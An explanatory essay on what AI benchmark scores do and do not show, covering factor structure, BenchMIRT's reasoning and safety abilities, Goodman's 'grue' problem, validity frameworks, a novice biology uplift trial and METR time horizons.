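Four of Zhu's benchmarks imitate paid professional work or tasks with many steps. They did not form a separate factor, which suggests that they measure much the same thing as academic tests. Yet three factors predicted scores on a left-out professional benchmark better than one factor did. The gain was small, reducing error by about 4 per cent of the variation in scores, and one factor did better when Zhu used methods based on decision trees. The predictions also drew on the other three professional benchmarks. Leaving out all four at once would test whether academic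 scores alone predict professional ones.

The number of factors depends on the models, the tests and the analyst's rule for when to stop adding factors. Zhu recounts earlier studies that found three factors in 27 tasks and eight in 44 benchmarks. The structure can also change as new models appear. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) cites Krakauer's preliminary analysis of four benchmarks, in which the main component accounted for 92 per cent of the variation among models from 2023 and 2024. Its share fell to 64 per cent when the analysis included models that reason at length before answering.

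### Safety scores that measure reasoning

One benchmark's score can also combine several abilities. *BenchMIRT* (2026), from the non-profit research institute Ai2, fits an item response model with several abilities to the results of 100 openly available models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. The fit used no information about what each benchmark was supposed to measure. Ai2 found two main abilities, which it identified as general reasoning and safety.

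The table shows how strongly some benchmark scores correlate with each ability. It leaves out plus and minus signs.

| Benchmark | Intended to measure | Reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Reasoning | 0.97 | 0.21 |
| HarmBench | Safety | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| XSTest | Safety | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| BBQ | Safety | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| WMDP | Safety | 0.89 | 0.21 |

BBQ tests whether models rely on social stereotypes. In one question, a grandfather and his grandson are trying to book a taxi, and the model has to keep track of who is who. A model may therefore fail because it mixed up the two people, and a model that reasons better will score higher even if it relies on stereotypes just as much.

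WMDP covers dangerous knowledge of biology, chemistry and computer security. Ai2 counts a lack of that knowledge as the safe result, so models that reason better score lower. An improvement in reasoning alone would make a model look safer on BBQ and more dangerous on WMDP, and the two changes could cancel out in an average of the scores.

BenchMIRT correctly predicted whether a model would pass a question left out of the fit 79 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for a baseline that assumes each model does as well on every question as on the benchmark overall. However, ranking models by their plain average score predicted their order on left-out questions slightly better than BenchMIRT did.

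All 100 models came out by March 2025. Ai2 warns that a different set of benchmarks could produce different abilities. The two main abilities were safety and reasoning, which isn't surprising given that the set had ten safety benchmarks and six for reasoning. A set with many tests of tool use or image recognition might have split reasoning into parts.

### Two descriptions of the same results

Even a perfect statistical summary of existing scores doesn't determine what to expect on new work. The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised this problem in the 1950s with an invented word, "grue". An emerald is grue if it is green and somebody examines it before a certain date, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue. The same observations therefore support both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", which imply different colors for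 emeralds first examined after that date.

Reynolds applies this to a model that answers legal questions correctly when the relevant texts come with each question. We could describe its success as "legal reasoning" or as "answering legal questions with the text supplied", and both descriptions fit every result. Suppose a lawyer then asks the model to research a point of current law. It should do well if it has a general ability in legal reasoning, but if it can only work with supplied texts, it may miss the case that decides the matter.

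To tell the two descriptions apart, an evaluator has to test the model under a condition where they predict different results, for instance by withholding the texts and asking the model to find them. Another thousand questions of the same kind wouldn't help, because both descriptions predict success on them. Adding mathematics and programming tests wouldn't help much either if those tests also supply everything the model needs.

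Goodman answered that we should prefer terms that have worked well in past predictions, as "green" has. "Legal reasoning" has long worked well in predictions about people, since a lawyer who can analyse a case can usually also look one up, but it has a much shorter record for language models. Reynolds doesn't rely on past use alone and asks evaluators to state exactly which extension they are making, so that someone can test it.

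### Why two good studies may not connect

People often combine studies to estimate from a benchmark how well a model will do in real work. Reynolds gives an invented example in which one study finds that a model answers 90 per cent of legal questions correctly when given the text, and another finds that lawyers catch 99 per cent of the fabricated citations in memos drafted by a research tool. Someone might multiply the two error rates and conclude that only one memo in a thousand will be wrong, but neither study measured omissions. If the tool overlooks a decisive case in a fifth of its memos, and the lawyers check only the citations in front of them, a fifth of the final memos will be defective.

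Something similar happened with real products. Companies advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations because they drew on trusted databases. As Reynolds recounts, Magesh and colleagues later found that tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated on more than 17 per cent of queries.

The results of two studies cannot always be combined, even when both studies cover the same systems, requests and outcome. Suppose one study finds that systems with higher benchmark scores produce fewer defective drafts, and another finds that lawyers catch 90 per cent of the defects. In the invented figures below, the lawyers catch every fabricated citation but none of the omitted cases.

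| Per 100 drafts | High-scoring system | Low-scoring system |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts with a fabricated citation | 5 | 40 |
| Drafts with an omitted case | 5 | 0 |
| Defects left, predicted from the 90% catch rate | 1 | 4 |
| Defects actually left | 5 | 0 |

The lawyers catch 45 of the 50 defects, and the high-scoring system produces better drafts, but its memos are worse after review. The prediction assumes that once we know a draft is defective, it makes no difference which system wrote it. That assumption fails here because the two systems make different kinds of mistake. Publishing the types of error as well as the totals would have revealed the problem.

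### Evidence for an extension

Psychologists and educational researchers ask whether a particular conclusion drawn from a test score is valid, rather than whether the test is valid in general. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) adapts this approach to machine learning and sets out which assumptions each kind of conclusion needs in addition to the score.

| Inference | What it concludes | What it needs |
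|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | The model would score the same on more items from the same source | A large random sample that the model has not been fitted to |
| Extrapolation | It would do as well on other relevant benchmarks | Stable performance across related problems, data and ways of scoring |
| Conceptualisation | It would do as well at the task itself | Problems, data and scoring that represent the task |
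| Predictability | No model could do better than the best so far | A wide range of models, enough data, and no important information missing |
| Decision | Someone should act on the result | A decision rule that reflects costs and benefits, treats groups fairly and has no harmful wider effects |

Model rankings often extend to other benchmarks better than scores do. Researchers built a new version of ImageNet, an image-classification benchmark, by following its original method of collecting pictures. Models did 11 to 14 per cent worse on the new version but stayed in the same order. Other image collections gave similar results. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet can show which models are better at classifying images, but not how often those models will be right elsewhere.

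A reliable ranking would show our accountant which model to choose, but not whether she can trust it with her ledgers. Rankings also don't always carry over from tests to practical tasks. Reynolds cites a study by Jung and colleagues that gave language models questionnaires designed to measure prejudice in people. For sexism and racism, the models' ranking on the questionnaires ran opposite to their ranking by behaviour in matched practical tasks.

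The predictability inference resembles a rule-out because it infers that better models would fail from the failure of every model so far. In the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 teams tried to predict outcomes for 15-year-olds from survey data, and even the best predictions were poor. Later interviews showed that the survey had missed useful information, such as one child's strong support from people outside her immediate family. Poor results from many models may therefore be due to the data they were given.

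The most direct evidence that a result extends to other work comes from testing a sample of that work. In Reynolds's main example, which uses invented results, a law firm tests a research tool on 200 past requests about termination clauses and 200 about notice periods. Lawyers review the memos and find one defective memo on termination clauses and 18 on notice periods. The firm accepts a defect rate of up to 3 per cent. With 95 per cent confidence, the rate for termination clauses is below 2.35 per cent, so the firm can use the tool for those requests but not for requests about notice periods.

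This test doesn't show that the benchmark predicted anything, since the firm tried only one system, with one benchmark score. Checking the prediction would require testing several systems with different scores on the same requests. The firm can decide about its own tool without that comparison, but it needs to test the tool again when the supplier changes the underlying model.

### A trial in a laboratory

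In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) compared people's laboratory results with what benchmarks might have led us to expect. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use leading language models. Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together modelled the steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The core steps were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles.

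Hong and colleagues report that leading models outperform experts on benchmarks of biological knowledge, experimental procedures and troubleshooting. They used scores on such tests to choose the models for the trial. But only 4 of the 77 people with model access (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent).

With so few completions, the trial can't show that the models made no difference. Two more successes would have put the model group ahead. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about a quarter of the internet group's completion rate to 2.6 times that rate, or 17 per cent. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 19 and 40 per cent. At the rate they saw, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

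Other results suggest a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 69 per cent of the model group succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The model group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 recorded steps. An analysis added after the trial combined all the tasks and estimated that model access would make success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.6 times.

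The experts had also misjudged how hard each task would be. They expected growing cells to be difficult because people usually learn it from someone in the laboratory, but more than half of the internet group managed it. The DNA and virus tasks were much harder for novices than expert advice and pilot tests had suggested. Anyone using expert ratings to infer success on one task from another would have started with misleading estimates of difficulty.

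These results are consistent with the benchmark scores, because the benchmarks tested models alone on expert-written questions, while the trial tested whether novices did better with a model than with the internet. A model could know more than most experts and still help novices little if websites already supply the information they need, or if the main obstacle is manual skill. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

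Novices may also have been unable to get the models' best answers. Four in ten of the novices with model access never uploaded an image, and those who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices, unlike experts, often can't recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question. But part of the problem was the models themselves, which often gave incorrect sequences and materials for the DNA task, even though one of the benchmarks used to choose the models covers that kind of work.

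The result is weak evidence about newer models. Participants began with systems such as OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, and GPT-5 became available only about two weeks before the end. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the trial as an estimate of the worst case, because later models, better tools and more practised users could change the outcome. The laboratory also supplied the equipment and materials, and participants did the tasks separately, so completing the core sequence wouldn't show that someone could run a whole project.

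Benchmark scores have risen since then, but we can't infer from that how much the laboratory results would change. Repeating the trial with several generations of models would test whether people who use higher-scoring models also do better in the laboratory, which a single trial with one set of models can't test.

### Time horizons in other kinds of work

METR's tasks are mostly computing work. Someone who takes a 16-hour horizon to mean that a model can do 16 hours of any office work about half the time is therefore extrapolating to other benchmarks, and often to work that no benchmark covers.

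The growth rate seems to hold in at least one neighbouring field. The AI Security Institute's February estimate for cyber tasks, a doubling every 4.7 months, matches the rate that METR's figures imply between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6. This is weak evidence about more distant fields, because METR's suite includes cyber tasks.

The length of the time horizon carries over less well, even within AI research. METR estimates that the early version of Claude Mythos Preview passes 80 per cent of tasks that take a person about three hours. Yet OpenAI estimated that in October its agents succeeded at only 46 per cent of real research tasks lasting two to four hours. Those agents used other models, and OpenAI may have judged success differently, so we can't attribute the gap to the work alone. But if OpenAI's estimates are sound, its agents had a horizon of only a few hours on that work, far short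 of the 16 hours a company might have planned for.

In fields where tasks depend mainly on knowledge, the time a task takes a person is a poor guide to its difficulty for an AI, so the AI's success rate may hardly fall as tasks get longer. The task length at which it succeeds 50 per cent of the time is then hard to estimate and gives little help in deciding which tasks to give it.

A language model without a robot can't complete even a five-minute laboratory task that involves handling liquids. It can only advise someone, so the result depends on that person's skill as well as the model's. A horizon for such work would have to be specific to a kind of user, and it would probably be much longer for a skilled technician than for the trial's novices.
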